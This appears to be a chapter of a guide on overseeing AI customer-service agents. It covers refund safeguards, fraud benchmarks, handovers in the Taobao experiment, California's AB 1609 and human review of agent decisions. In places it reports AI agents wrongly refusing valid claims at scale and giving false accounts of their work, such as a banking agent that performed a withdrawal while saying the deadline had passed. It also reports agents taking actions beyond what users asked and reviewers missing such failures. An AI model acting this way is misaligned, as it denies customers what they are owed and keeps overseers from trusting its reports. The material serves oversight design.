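Handling one conversation at a time or locking the customer's record for a whole conversation would achieve this, but either would make customers wait. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) recommends finding conflicts before an action's effects become visible to others. The refund tool can do this by locking the customer's record, reading the total again, saving the new refund as pending and releasing the lock, all in a fraction of a second. On the slower of the two April calls, the tool would then find $160 already paid or pending, and the software would send that case to a person. If a payment fails,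 the software removes the pending entry.

### One mistaken rule, repeated

Suppose that each month the company receives 1,000 valid fault claims after day 30, shared equally among 20 human representatives. If one representative misreads the policy and refuses every such claim, 50 customers lose $80 each, or $4,000 in total. If an AI agent handles all the claims and makes the same mistake, 1,000 customers lose a total of $80,000. A customer who tries again would probably reach a different human representative, but the AI agent gives the same answer again.

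The AI agent isn't necessarily worse on average. If it and each representative had the same 5% chance of misreading the rule, the expected number of wrongful refusals would be 50 a month either way. With people, the company would usually have 0, 50 or 100 wrongful refusals, depending on whether none, one or two representatives misread the rule. With the AI agent, it would usually have none and occasionally have 1,000. The large error is also easier to fix. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) notes that a single correction resolves many failures when they share a cause. The harm therefore depends mostly on how long it takes someone to notice the error.

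"Algorithmic monoculture" is the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a kind. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises work by Kleinberg and Raghavan showing that a shared scoring rule can cause correlated failures and leave society worse off than independent evaluators who make more random errors. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture makes the same people more likely to lose out everywhere. They add that one system can combine several algorithms and do at least as well as those algorithms would separately.

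A company could apply that idea by having several models judge each difficult refusal, but the models may all make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' answers resembled each other more than they resembled the right answers, especially if the models were large or came from the same developer.

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) found a similar pattern outside customer service, among the wrong actions that 14 fast AI systems chose despite having the facts right. Of these errors, 56% occurred in situations where at least seven of the systems failed, compared with 16% expected by chance. GPT-6.1, which reasons for longer, chose correctly in 88% of situations overall but in only 40% of those where all 14 fast systems failed. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence that a decision is correct than agreement between two people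 who work independently.

A failure at Instagram shows how far one error can spread. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska describes an AI-assisted support tool that helped people locked out of their accounts. Because of a bug in separate code, the system didn't properly check whether the email address someone gave belonged to the account, so it sent password reset links to strangers. They could then log in if the owner hadn't turned on two-factor authentication.

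The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected. The breach began on April 17. Meta discovered it on May 31, more than six weeks later, and disabled the tool the same day. Meta described its Nebraska count as an upper bound because the real owners may have requested some of the resets. By Meta's account, the AI tool itself worked as intended, so testing only the model's replies might not have revealed the bug.

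Several signs can reveal a repeated or accumulated error sooner:

- Refusals for one reason rise suddenly, especially after a change to the model, prompt, policy or a tool.
- The AI agent refuses every claim of one type.
- Human representatives overturn decisions under one rule far more often than under others.
- Many customers come back about the same kind of refusal.
- The amount paid differs from the amount the guard checked.
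- A customer's refunds exceed the limit once somebody adds up all channels and accounts.
- Handovers fall although the mix of cases hasn't changed.
- Account changes appear with no successful identity check before them.

The company should track refusal rates by rule as well as overall. If fault claims after day 30 make up 2% of cases, wrongly refusing all of them raises the overall refusal rate by at most two percentage points, which might look like an ordinary fluctuation. Whoever finds such an error should stop it first, and then the company can find and repay the customers it affected.

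### How AI agents handle dishonest customers

Some customers lie about who they are or what the company owes them. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tests AI agents against both kinds of lie. It uses the invented bank from *τ-Knowledge* and gives the agent 17 tools for tasks such as moving money and changing contact details. Pai and Xian wrote 150 scenarios by hand and used 107 in the published runs: nine for each of ten types of fraud, plus 17 longer attacks in which an earlier event makes a later, ordinary-looking request unsafe.

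GPT-5.4 Nano played the dishonest caller. Pai and Xian avoided models with heavy safety training for this role because those models often declined to play a fraudster, which would have made the AI agents look safer than they were.

GPT-5.4 Nano also judged the transcripts. A run counted as secure only if it met every requirement written for that scenario, so an AI agent could refuse the request and still fail. Requirements included revealing no protected details, recognising the warning sign and giving the right reason for any escalation.

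Gemini 3.6 Flash was secure in 64.5% of scenarios, Nemotron-3 Ultra in 57.9%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 53.3% and gpt-oss-120b in 49.5%. None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026. The table adds up the four models' results for some categories.

| Type of fraud | Secure runs, all four models |
|---|---|
| Misuse of a card or its security settings | 30 of 36 |
| Taking over someone else's account | 24 of 36 |
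| Use of stolen personal details | 20 of 36 |
| False claims by the account's own customer | 16 of 36 |
| Payments that a criminal has tricked the customer into making | 14 of 36 |
| Longer attacks that build on earlier events | 25 of 68 |
| Moving money on behalf of criminals | 5 of 36 |

False claims by the account's own customer are the category closest to dishonest refund requests. The models handled fewer than half of these claims securely, with scores ranging from two to seven out of nine.

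These runs gave the AI agents the relevant policy documents. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find the documents itself, its score fell to 51.0%. Pai and Xian plausibly attribute the drop to poor retrieval, but they ran each scenario only once, so chance may explain some of the drop and some of the differences between models. The scores may also be too high, because the judge could pass a conversation that sounded cautious even though the AI agent had made a forbidden change. The researchers plan to add software that inspects tool calls and account changes directly.

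### What an identity check can and cannot do

Pai and Xian call identity verification the most important control in their bank, because account takeover, invented identities and the misuse of stolen details all depend on getting past it. This is their interpretation of the scenarios. They didn't compare AI agents with weaker and stronger identity checks, so they have no estimate of how many attacks a better check would stop.

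Their results also show why a company can't rely on identity checks alone. A customer who moves money for criminals or invents a fault may be who they claim to be. In the headphones case, confirming that the message came from the buyer doesn't confirm that the left side has stopped working.

A stranger may also know enough about a customer to pass a basic check, so the company can require stronger proof of identity for riskier actions. An email address and postcode might be enough to discuss an order, while changing the delivery address or the password could require a code sent to contact details already on file.

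Restricting where refunds go limits the losses from a mistaken identity check, because an impostor who passes the check can't simply redirect the money to a new card. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer wants $989.70 refunded to a credit card on their profile. A general check would allow this because the card is valid for that customer, but the shop's policy permits refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The software has saved the order's payment history, so it blocks the refund to the credit card, and the customer accepts a refund to the original gift card.

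The company also needs to remember failed checks. Many of Pai and Xian's harder scenarios involve a request that would be acceptable from a customer with a clean history but not after an earlier failure or admission. If the AI agent forgets a failed check when the chat ends, the customer starts the next chat with a clean history. The company can store the failure on the account and require stronger proof next time. It shouldn't treat one failure as evidence of fraud, because honest customers mistype their postcodes and move house.

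### What stricter checks cost honest customers

*FraudBench* can't show how many honest customers an AI agent would turn away, because all the published runs involve attacks. An agent that became more suspicious of everyone could score higher while serving honest customers worse. Pai and Xian recognise this and plan to pair attacks with similar legitimate requests and report security and service separately.

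The headphones company can estimate the cost for itself. Suppose it receives 1,000 fault claims a month, each for $80, and 20 of them are dishonest. It considers asking every customer for extra proof, which would stop 75% of the dishonest claims but also cause 5% of honest customers to fail the check or give up.

The company would avoid paying 15 dishonest claims, worth $1,200 in total. But 49 honest customers would lose $3,920 that the company owed them. If a dollar lost by a customer counts the same as a dollar lost by the company, requiring the extra proof is worthwhile only when more than 6.25% of claims are dishonest. Including the cost of examining the proof raises that threshold.

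The company should therefore ask for extra proof only where dishonest claims are much more common than average, for instance when its records contradict the customer.

Extra proof is also becoming less reliable. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 29 people who handle refunds for merchants or shopping platforms. They described false claims backed by realistic AI-made pictures of defects. When merchants asked for more evidence, customers often refused, and checking the evidence could cost more than the product was worth. Interviews can't establish how common such fraud is, but they suggest that a company shouldn't place much weight on a photo. Having the customer send the item back lets the company inspect it, but adds postage and delay.

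When a wrongful accusation costs more than the fraud, the company needs strong evidence before acting. One task in *Argo-Bench* (2026) has AI agents search a company's records for couriers who share false refunds with regular customers. Each such partnership costs the company about $140 in refunds, while wrongly removing an honest courier costs about $384 in lost profit. On those two figures alone, removing a courier makes sense only if the chance of fraud is above 73% (384/(384 + 140)). Honest couriers and customers with bad luck far outnumber the guilty ones. Four of 14 models got full marks on the task and the other ten got zero.

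A company's own tests should include honest and dishonest versions of similar requests. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) studies whether AI agents falsely deny what customers are owed. It uses 64 cases in which the customer is entitled to a remedy and 48 in which refusal is correct. For the headphones policy, one test customer could be a buyer who has moved house and gives the old postcode at the second attempt, and another could be a stranger who never gets it right. The company can then count how many strangers pass the check and how many buyers fail it, and see how both numbers change when it tightens the check.

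## Handing a case to a human representative

Many of the safeguards described so far send difficult cases to a person. But the case may reach that person after the customer has lost patience, or the person may know nothing about it or have no more authority than the AI agent.

### What should trigger a handover

| Trigger | How software can recognise it | Headphones example |
|---|---|---|
| Customer request | A button, or words such as "let me talk to someone" | The customer asks for a person before describing the problem |
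| Lack of authority | A guard compares the planned action with the limits | The refund would bring the customer's 90-day total to $210 |
| No progress | A count of repeated questions or failed tool calls | The AI agent has asked for the order number three times |
| Risk flag | A rule or detector that runs on every message | The headphones burned the customer |
| Frustration | A model that reads the wording of each message | "I've already told you the left side is dead" |

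Customers should not have to justify asking for a human representative. If the AI agent responds by offering to help first, some customers will give up, and the company may count them as people who never needed a handover.

Ordinary code can check whether a refund exceeds the AI agent's authority as soon as it has the price and the earlier refunds. If it does, the agent can hand the case to a human representative before saying anything that makes the refund sound certain.

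Alibaba's Taobao uses two monitoring programs, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. One checks for requests that have moved outside the categories the AI agent can handle. The other checks for signs of customer frustration, including doubts about who or what is answering.

Customer frustration works best as a backup trigger, because software can't detect it until the conversation has already gone badly. If it causes many handovers, the company should read those conversations to find out which other trigger should have fired earlier.

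An AI agent that hands over cases too readily makes customers wait needlessly. Pricing can also influence when cases are handed over. PYMNTS reports that Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes. This removes one reason for a company to avoid handovers, but Zendesk now earns nothing from them.

### What should pass with the case

In an example chat from Wang and colleagues, a customer who had paid 653 for a product asked why the refund was only 598. The AI agent replied that the refund had gone through and there was no problem. After a representative took over, the customer had to ask again where the money was, confirm the order number and repeat the price. The representative then found that the refund had left out a service fee, and paid the rest.

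A short note with the order number, the two amounts and the AI agent's mistaken reply would have spared the customer most of this. For a headphones customer who has already had $130 in refunds, the note might look like this:

| Part of the note | Entry |
|---|---|
| Facts checked | Identity confirmed; $80 headphones, delivered 34 days ago; $130 refunded in the past 90 days |
| Facts not checked | The customer reports that the left side has stopped working |
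| Policy applied | Fault claim, within 12 months; the total would exceed the AI agent's $200 limit |
| Actions taken | No refund issued |
| Promises made | A reply from a person today; nothing about the outcome |
| Open question | Should the company pay the $80 even though the total would be $210? |

The open question shows the representative which decision remains. Without it, a representative in a hurry might read "exceeds the limit" as a reason to refuse. The list of promises matters because the customer will expect the company to keep them, and a representative who doesn't know about one may contradict it.

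An AI agent's summary can be false or incomplete, so software should fill in the facts and actions in the handoff note from tool results, and the note should link to the customer's original messages.

At handover, the software should withdraw the AI agent's write tools for that case. Otherwise the agent and the representative might both issue the same refund.

### The Taobao experiment

Alibaba tested handovers on Taobao from August 15 to 31, 2024, with 647 randomly selected human representatives. It randomly assigned 302 of them to supervise an AI agent on eligible chats while handling all other chats themselves. The other 345 handled every chat without the AI agent. Wang and colleagues compared how each group's results had changed since the first half of August.

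The data cover 680,676 chats, of which 5.8% were eligible for the AI agent because they involved standardised issues. The representatives were remote gig workers who handled about three chats at once and followed written procedures laid out as decision trees. After 43% of chats, the customer contacted support again within seven days.

| Chats | Duration | Rating, on a five-point scale | Recontact rate |
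|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2% shorter | No significant change | No significant change |
| Eligible for the AI agent | 16.8% shorter | 0.412 points lower | No significant change |
| Left to people | 1.8% shorter | 0.091 points higher | No significant change |

The AI agent may well have left more problems unsolved in eligible chats. The estimated rise in recontact was 2.3 percentage points, though the margin of error allows for anything from a slight fall to a rise of about five points. When the researchers analysed the data by hour instead of by day, the estimated rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant.

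Chats left to people seem to have improved because representatives could give them more attention. They switched away from these chats less often and spent six seconds less away from each one, a small change given the average of 213 seconds.

### Results by type of handover

People took over about 65% of the eligible chats that the AI agent started, so it finished only about 2% of all chats alone. The researchers sorted the eligible chats by what prompted the handover, if any, and matched each with a similar chat that a representative in the other group had handled from the start.

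| What happened | Share of AI-agent chats | Duration | Rating | Recontact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical handover: the request exceeded the AI agent's abilities | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No significant change | No significant change |
| Emotional handover: software detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 0.928 points lower | 6 points higher |
| The representative stepped in first | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 0.524 points lower | 3.2 points lower, weak evidence |
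| No handover | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | 0.858 points lower | No significant change |

Wang and colleagues calculated these published durations as differences in logarithms and read the differences as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. With the correct conversion, chats with no handover were about 48% shorter and those with an emotional handover about 50% longer.

Technical handovers added time but preserved quality. This supports letting an AI agent try standard requests, provided it recognises those it can't handle.

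After chats with no handover, customers came back no more often than after chats with a person, but they gave much lower ratings. Wang and colleagues think the AI agent's communication style is the likely reason. It is also possible that some customers got a wrong answer and gave up, which would lower the ratings without raising the recontact rate.

Success also depended heavily on the type of issue. In the researchers' breakdown, the AI agent finished about 46% of payment chats alone but only about 8% of after-sales chats, the category closest to the headphones claim. A company that looked only at the 35% average would have greatly overestimated how many refund chats the AI agent could finish alone.

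The comparisons by type of handover are weaker evidence than the overall results, because Alibaba did not randomise the type of handover. The researchers matched chats on 12 characteristics, including the type of issue and the tone of the first message, but couldn't match on how the conversation developed. Every customer in the emotional group became frustrated or doubtful, while many of their matches probably never did. Part of the 0.928-point gap may therefore reflect differences between the customers rather than how well representatives handled them.

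In chats with no handover, the same problem makes the AI agent look faster than it was, because many of the harder chats had gone to people.

Only 17% of customers left a rating, and the matched comparison of emotional handovers includes just 446 rated chats. The AI agent dates from 2024, so its failure rate is weak evidence of how often current models fail.

### Effort and timing after an emotional handover

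Representatives did less after emotional handovers than after the other two kinds. A language model rated their messages, and human raters who rated a sample agreed with the model at least 92% of the time.

| After the handover | Technical | Representative stepped in | Emotional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 10.0 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| Average reply time, seconds | 20.0 | 18.7 | 21.0 |
| Representative's share of the chat's exchanges | 65% | 60% | 43% |
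| Information seeking, from 1 to 3 | 1.57 | 1.60 | 1.47 |
| Quality of solutions, from 1 to 3 | 1.86 | 1.86 | 1.71 |
| Chats with proactive help | 58% | 57% | 44% |
| Empathy, from 1 to 3 | 1.73 | 1.69 | 1.71 |

Representatives were as polite to frustrated customers as to others, but asked them fewer questions and offered them less. Wang and colleagues suggest this was learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they believe their actions make no difference. Pay may also have contributed, because the quality bonus applied to chats left to people, while pay for eligible chats depended on volume.

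Some of the apparent drop in effort may come from how the researchers measured it. A person who joins late will have a smaller share of the conversation however hard they work. The language model was also instructed to score conservatively when a chat contained little evidence, so shorter exchanges would tend to get lower scores. The figures are simple averages, not adjusted for differences between cases.

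The timing of a handover may explain effort better than who starts it. Emotional handovers usually came late in the chat, after frustration had built up. Technical handovers and those that representatives started came much earlier, and these two kinds took similar effort.

Early interventions were also followed by fewer recontacts than emotional handovers, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in ratings is less certain because the margins of error are wide. Representatives chose when to step in, so they may have picked the chats that were easiest to resolve.

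A company could test the effect of handover timing by randomly assigning customers to one of two sensitivity settings on its frustration detector. If earlier handovers reduce repeat contacts, they may be worth the extra work for representatives.

More recent field evidence is mixed. In the T-Tech comparison described earlier, automation made no significant difference to how well people resolved cases. But Wang and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Zhang and Narayandas that found AI assistance worked poorly in chats that had to make up for an earlier service failure. *When AI Decides*, by Fang, Yuan and Zhang, reports a much larger experiment, with nearly a million shoppers, on AI-generated offers of partial refunds that don't require a return. It bears more on what an AI agent should offer than on when it should hand over a case.

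### Specialised supervisors or mixed roles

Taobao's supervisors also handled their own chats. A company could instead have specialists who only watch the AI agent and take over when necessary, while other workers handle everything else. Wang and colleagues expect specialists to notice trouble sooner and be more willing to step in. But specialists might lose touch with ordinary cases, and they would spend their days with customers the AI agent had already annoyed. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, told the Tuck School of Business that such workers should get extra training, incentives and recognition.

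The experiment didn't compare the two arrangements, because everyone who supervised the AI agent had a mixed role. Its results do suggest that mixed roles are more attractive when only a small share of chats get worse. On Taobao, a small improvement in 94% of chats outweighed a large decline in the other 6%, so the average rating didn't fall.

If both effects stayed the same size, the average rating would start to fall once more than about 18% of chats were eligible for the AI agent. They would probably change, since an AI agent that handles more chats should also free up more of people's time. Still, gains elsewhere may not keep making up for poor ratings as a company expands its AI agent's role.

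The headphones company could start by having every representative handle claims and also work short shifts devoted to supervising conversations. Everyone would stay familiar with ordinary claims, and somebody would always be free to notice a conversation going wrong. The company should also base pay on how well representatives handle the troubled cases they take over, since paying by volume gives them little reason to work hard on a difficult one.

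### California's right to reach a person

The California law mentioned in the first section takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), it applies to businesses that provide goods and services to customers and have more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. A customer is a person whose account address is in California, so the company can be based elsewhere.

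During regular business hours, the company must offer a simple way to ask for a person, such as a menu option or a spoken request, in every channel where it provides customer service. It must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day.

Once the customer has reached a person, the company must try to keep any single wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour. The time limit for connecting doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. A company that has no telephone support when the law takes effect doesn't have to add it, provided customers can promptly reach a person in another way. Companies also must not present a chatbot as human.

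A company that misses a deadline doesn't automatically break the law. It meets the good-faith standard if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance. The law also excuses failures caused by emergencies, system outages and unforeseen circumstances beyond the company's control.

The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law directly. National Law Review notes that customers may still try to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law by arguing that a violation was an unlawful business practice.

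The California law exempts telephone and water services only if they comply with specified state service rules, and it exempts hospitals for communications related to health care, including billing. These exemptions are somewhat narrower than Doctorow (2026) describes in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots*, where he writes that the law doesn't cover phone companies, utilities, hospitals or credit reporting agencies.

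California already had a narrower law for food delivery, AB 578. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human* (Morehouse, 2026). Platforms must refund customers through their original payment method when an order goes wrong. According to Restaurant Dive, they must also let the customer reach a person, but only if automation can't resolve the problem.

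If an AI agent wrongly refuses the headphones claim and marks the case as resolved, a company under a rule like the one for food delivery could argue that automation had dealt with the problem. That argument wouldn't work under AB 1609, because the customer only has to ask for a human representative.

### Arguments over AB 1609

Supporters of the law argue that customers with unusual or urgent problems get stuck in automated systems that can't solve them. The bill's author, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the consequences can be serious when the issue is health care, housing or travel, according to the committee's analysis, *Customer service chatbots* (2026). His office accepts in *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly* that automated systems can handle routine requests efficiently. The bill's sponsor,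 the Communications Workers of America, is a union that represents customer-service staff and so has an interest in keeping those jobs.

The committee's analysis cites a company's survey of 594 consumers in which 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than get an immediate answer from an AI assistant. But at most 28% of that group would wait more than five minutes, so a 15-minute wait may be too long for many customers, and an appointment may be more useful.

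An earlier version of the bill would have addressed this better. It would have required online platforms to estimate the wait and let the customer choose between connecting as soon as possible and making an appointment, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted text has neither requirement, but a company can easily do both.

Many of the opponents' objections concern an earlier draft, which would have limited the wait for a person to five minutes and total hold time to ten. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), business groups argued that such limits would make staff rush. They gave the example of a caller who claims to be the executor of a dead customer's estate and wants to transfer a pension. Verifying that claim takes time, and rushing could help a fraudster. They also warned that the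 cost of extra staff would raise prices or cause layoffs.

The longer limits, the option of an appointment and the good-faith standard address much of the objection about rushing, but not the one about cost. CX Foundation (2026) reports a Gartner forecast that laws of this kind could raise demand for human help by as much as 30% over two years. Actual demand will depend partly on how often AI agents fail.

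InternetWorks, an industry group, told the Senate committee that offering a chatbot to even a few users could create costly duties towards all users, including those of free services, and so discourage useful AI. The enacted law weakens this argument because it excludes services with a free option and applies the duty to a large company's other customer-service channels too, so removing the chatbot wouldn't avoid it. The Business Software Alliance's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer service chatbots* (2026) objected to covering services that businesses sell to one another. The final text exempts channels meant only for business-to-business communication.

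In a September 4 letter, the Chamber still asked the governor to veto the final bill, arguing that the law should guarantee a person only when one is needed (TecnoAndroid, *California, legge anti chatbot*). Doctorow replies that if chatbots are as good as companies believe, customers will choose them anyway. The Chamber's proposal also leaves open who decides when a person is needed. If the company decides, its AI agent may be confident in exactly the cases where it is wrong.

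Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) proposed judging companies by whether they resolve customers' problems instead of by how quickly a person answers. This measure is closer to what customers want, but it can count a case as resolved when the customer has given up.

According to the same comment, the draft didn't require companies to record response times, which would make violations hard to prove. The enacted law doesn't either. Doctorow adds that California generally forbids recording a conversation without everyone's consent, so customers who record calls as evidence could get into legal trouble.

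Access to a person may also not help if that person has no authority. AB 1609 defines a "customer service agent" as a natural person who provides direct service or support, but does not specify what this person must be able to decide. A company could therefore connect the headphones customer within 15 minutes to someone who can only repeat the same refusal.

Doctorow, who supports the law, argues that this is already normal. He says many call-centre workers must follow scripts that rarely help, and are really there to absorb customers' anger. He offers no figures. In the Taobao results, representatives also followed scripts, but they handled technical handovers just as well as chats they had handled from the start. Still, the 43% recontact rate, in a service where people handled nearly all the chats, shows that talking to a person often doesn't settle the matter.

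Time in an escalation queue counts towards the one-hour limit on total waiting time, which gives companies a modest reason to choose the right person first. The headphones company should send refunds above the AI agent's limit directly to someone who can approve them, and disputed refusals to someone who can reverse them. It can then measure how often the first person who takes over a case can decide it.

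## Reviewing the AI agent's decisions

If the AI agent wrongly refuses the headphones claim on day 34 and the customer accepts the answer, nothing triggers a handover. The company therefore needs people to check decisions that seem settled as well as those that show signs of a problem.

### Before, during or after the decision

A person can approve a decision before it takes effect, watch the conversation as it happens, or read the case afterwards.

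| Form of review | What it can prevent | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The wrong payment or refusal itself | A person's time on every held case, and the customer's wait | Errors in cases that the software didn't hold, or that the approval screen doesn't show |
| Live monitoring | Further harm in the same conversation | Constant attention, mostly to conversations that go well | Fluent mistakes, and steps too fast for a person to follow |
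| Review afterwards | Repeats of the same error | Time spent on a sample | Errors outside the sample |

Live monitoring requires the most from people of the three, though it sounds the safest. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review research on human oversight in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They accept that watching live can catch mistakes early but argue that AI agents produce more material than a person can keep up with. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before anything visibly fails.

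A person watching the chat can also miss a choice that the AI agent never mentions, such as an assumption it made because its instructions were incomplete. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitors can find such choices and the evidence for them.

Reviewing a decision after the agent has acted lets the reviewer see the whole case without keeping the customer waiting. This suits refusals better than payments, because the company can still reverse a refusal.

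### Approval fatigue

People who approve many requests stop reading them closely. In a study described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked with an AI coding agent that asked for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

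Anthropic used the study to justify replacing these approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had none of their own work at risk, which may have made them careless. Still, the earlier break-even calculation assumed that reviewers catch 80% of errors. If they caught 13.6%, the loss at which a $4 approval pays for itself would rise from $100 to nearly $590.

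In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes before starting work. This suggests that people think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones, though they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach.

Asking less often may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

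| Group | Requests per person | Approval rate for excessive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18 | 40.3% |
| Approved only what a model had not already allowed | 10 | 46.1% |
| Wrote their own rules first | 10.9 | 66.8% |

The second group spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with about 8 for the first group, but didn't refuse more often. The third group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they left most decisions until the assistant asked, and then they usually said yes.

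Yan later added some people to the third group without random assignment, and some participants probably wanted the extras. In the first group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport. A company has a clearer standard, because its policy determines what counts as excessive. It should therefore settle as many cases as possible in advance and keep "ask a person" for those that need judgement.

An approval request should also tell the reviewer what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about AI agents damaging or mishandling files. In 31 of them, the approval request had shown a command instead of its effect. For a refund, the screen should read "Pay $150 to the original card; this customer's third refund in 90 days" instead of showing the tool call.

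Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate pauses before important approvals. They make these recommendations in a position paper, so a company should measure whether the steps work for its own staff. It can use Anthropic's method and occasionally place a fictitious wrong decision in the approval queue, with the payment disabled. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 such decisions, they are probably missing a large share of the real errors too.

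### Why a summary invites agreement

Suppose an approval screen reads: "Customer changed their mind. Day 34. Limit is 30 days. Recommend refusal." Every line is consistent with the policy, and the screen doesn't show the customer's own words, so even a careful reviewer will approve the refusal.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an AI agent that browses the web. Each had 12 participants, all from a large technology company. In the first study, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the basket contained two.

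The second study compared ways of summarising the agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions. Those who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable. The tasks differed between types of summary, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

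For the third study, the researchers redesigned the screen around the list of requirements, with links to the evidence. Accuracy was 77%, compared with 73% on the old screen, a difference too small to mean much with so few participants. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 on the new screen and 3.6 on the old one. The new screen put a green tick beside each requirement the agent reported meeting, even when the report was wrong.

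Active checking doesn't help if the reviewer checks the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code ran tests and inspected results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A reviewer of the headphones case could likewise confirm the price, delivery date and refund history without opening the customer's message.

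The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. If approving the agent's refusal takes one click and overturning it requires a form, the company should expect reviewers to approve too many refusals.

To judge independently, a reviewer needs:

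- the customer's original messages
- the order and refund records, taken directly from the company's systems
- the policy text that applied on that day, including the neighbouring rules
- every tool call and its result, including failed ones
- the AI agent's replies to the customer

Reviewers need to see the agent's replies and tool calls side by side. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) describes a typical case from tests of a banking agent, in which a customer asked to withdraw from a credit agreement after the deadline. The agent carried out the withdrawal, then answered a follow-up question by saying the deadline had passed. A reviewer who saw only the reply would think the agent had correctly refused, while the tool call alone would look like a completed request.

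An explanation from the AI agent can't replace these records. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) calls an attached account of the agent's checks "a narrative of due diligence rather than evidence".

What a reviewer sees first also matters, because people tend to agree with an answer they see before forming their own. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), asking people to decide before they see the AI system's recommendation reduces over-reliance, while explanations can increase it. But explanations help when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone.

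The reviewer of the headphones case could therefore first see the message, the records and both time limits, and choose between "fault", "change of mind" and "unclear". The software would show the AI agent's decision only after the reviewer had chosen. This takes longer than clicking "approve", so the company may want to use it for a sample of cases and for the most doubtful refusals.

### What a clean sample proves

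Suppose reviewers read 600 randomly chosen decisions and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^600. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.5%, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.5%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answer. An error rate of 0.5% would still mean about 50 errors in 10,000 decisions.

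A single error in the sample would raise the bound to about 0.8%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would require reviewing 3,000 decisions without finding an error, which at $4 per review would cost $12,000 instead of $2,400.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they miss a fifth of errors, the 0.5% limit applies only to those they would have noticed. Dividing it by 0.8 gives a limit for all errors of about 0.6%, or 62 in 10,000 decisions.

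Reviewers can miss more than a fifth of defects. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Two people independently checked the same 80 test conversations. One marked 15 as defective and the other marked 9, with 8 in common. The second person therefore caught only 8 of the first's 15. Nearly all the disagreements were real defects that one of them had overlooked.

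A company can estimate its own reviewers' miss rate the same way. The estimate will be too low if some errors are so subtle that both reviewers miss them.

A random sample may also include too few rare decisions to estimate their error rate well. If 5% of decisions are refusals, a sample of 600 will contain about 30 of them. Finding no mistakes among those 30 would show only that fewer than about 10% of refusals are wrong. This is another reason to sample refusals separately.

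### Risk-based samples

Reviewers find more errors if they concentrate on decisions with a warning sign, such as a customer message that could describe either a fault or a change of mind.

| Group | Decisions | Reviewed | Errors found | Each reviewed case represents | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | 1,000 | 400 | 40 | 2.5 cases | 100 |
| No warning sign | 9,000 | 200 | 2 | 45 cases | 90 |

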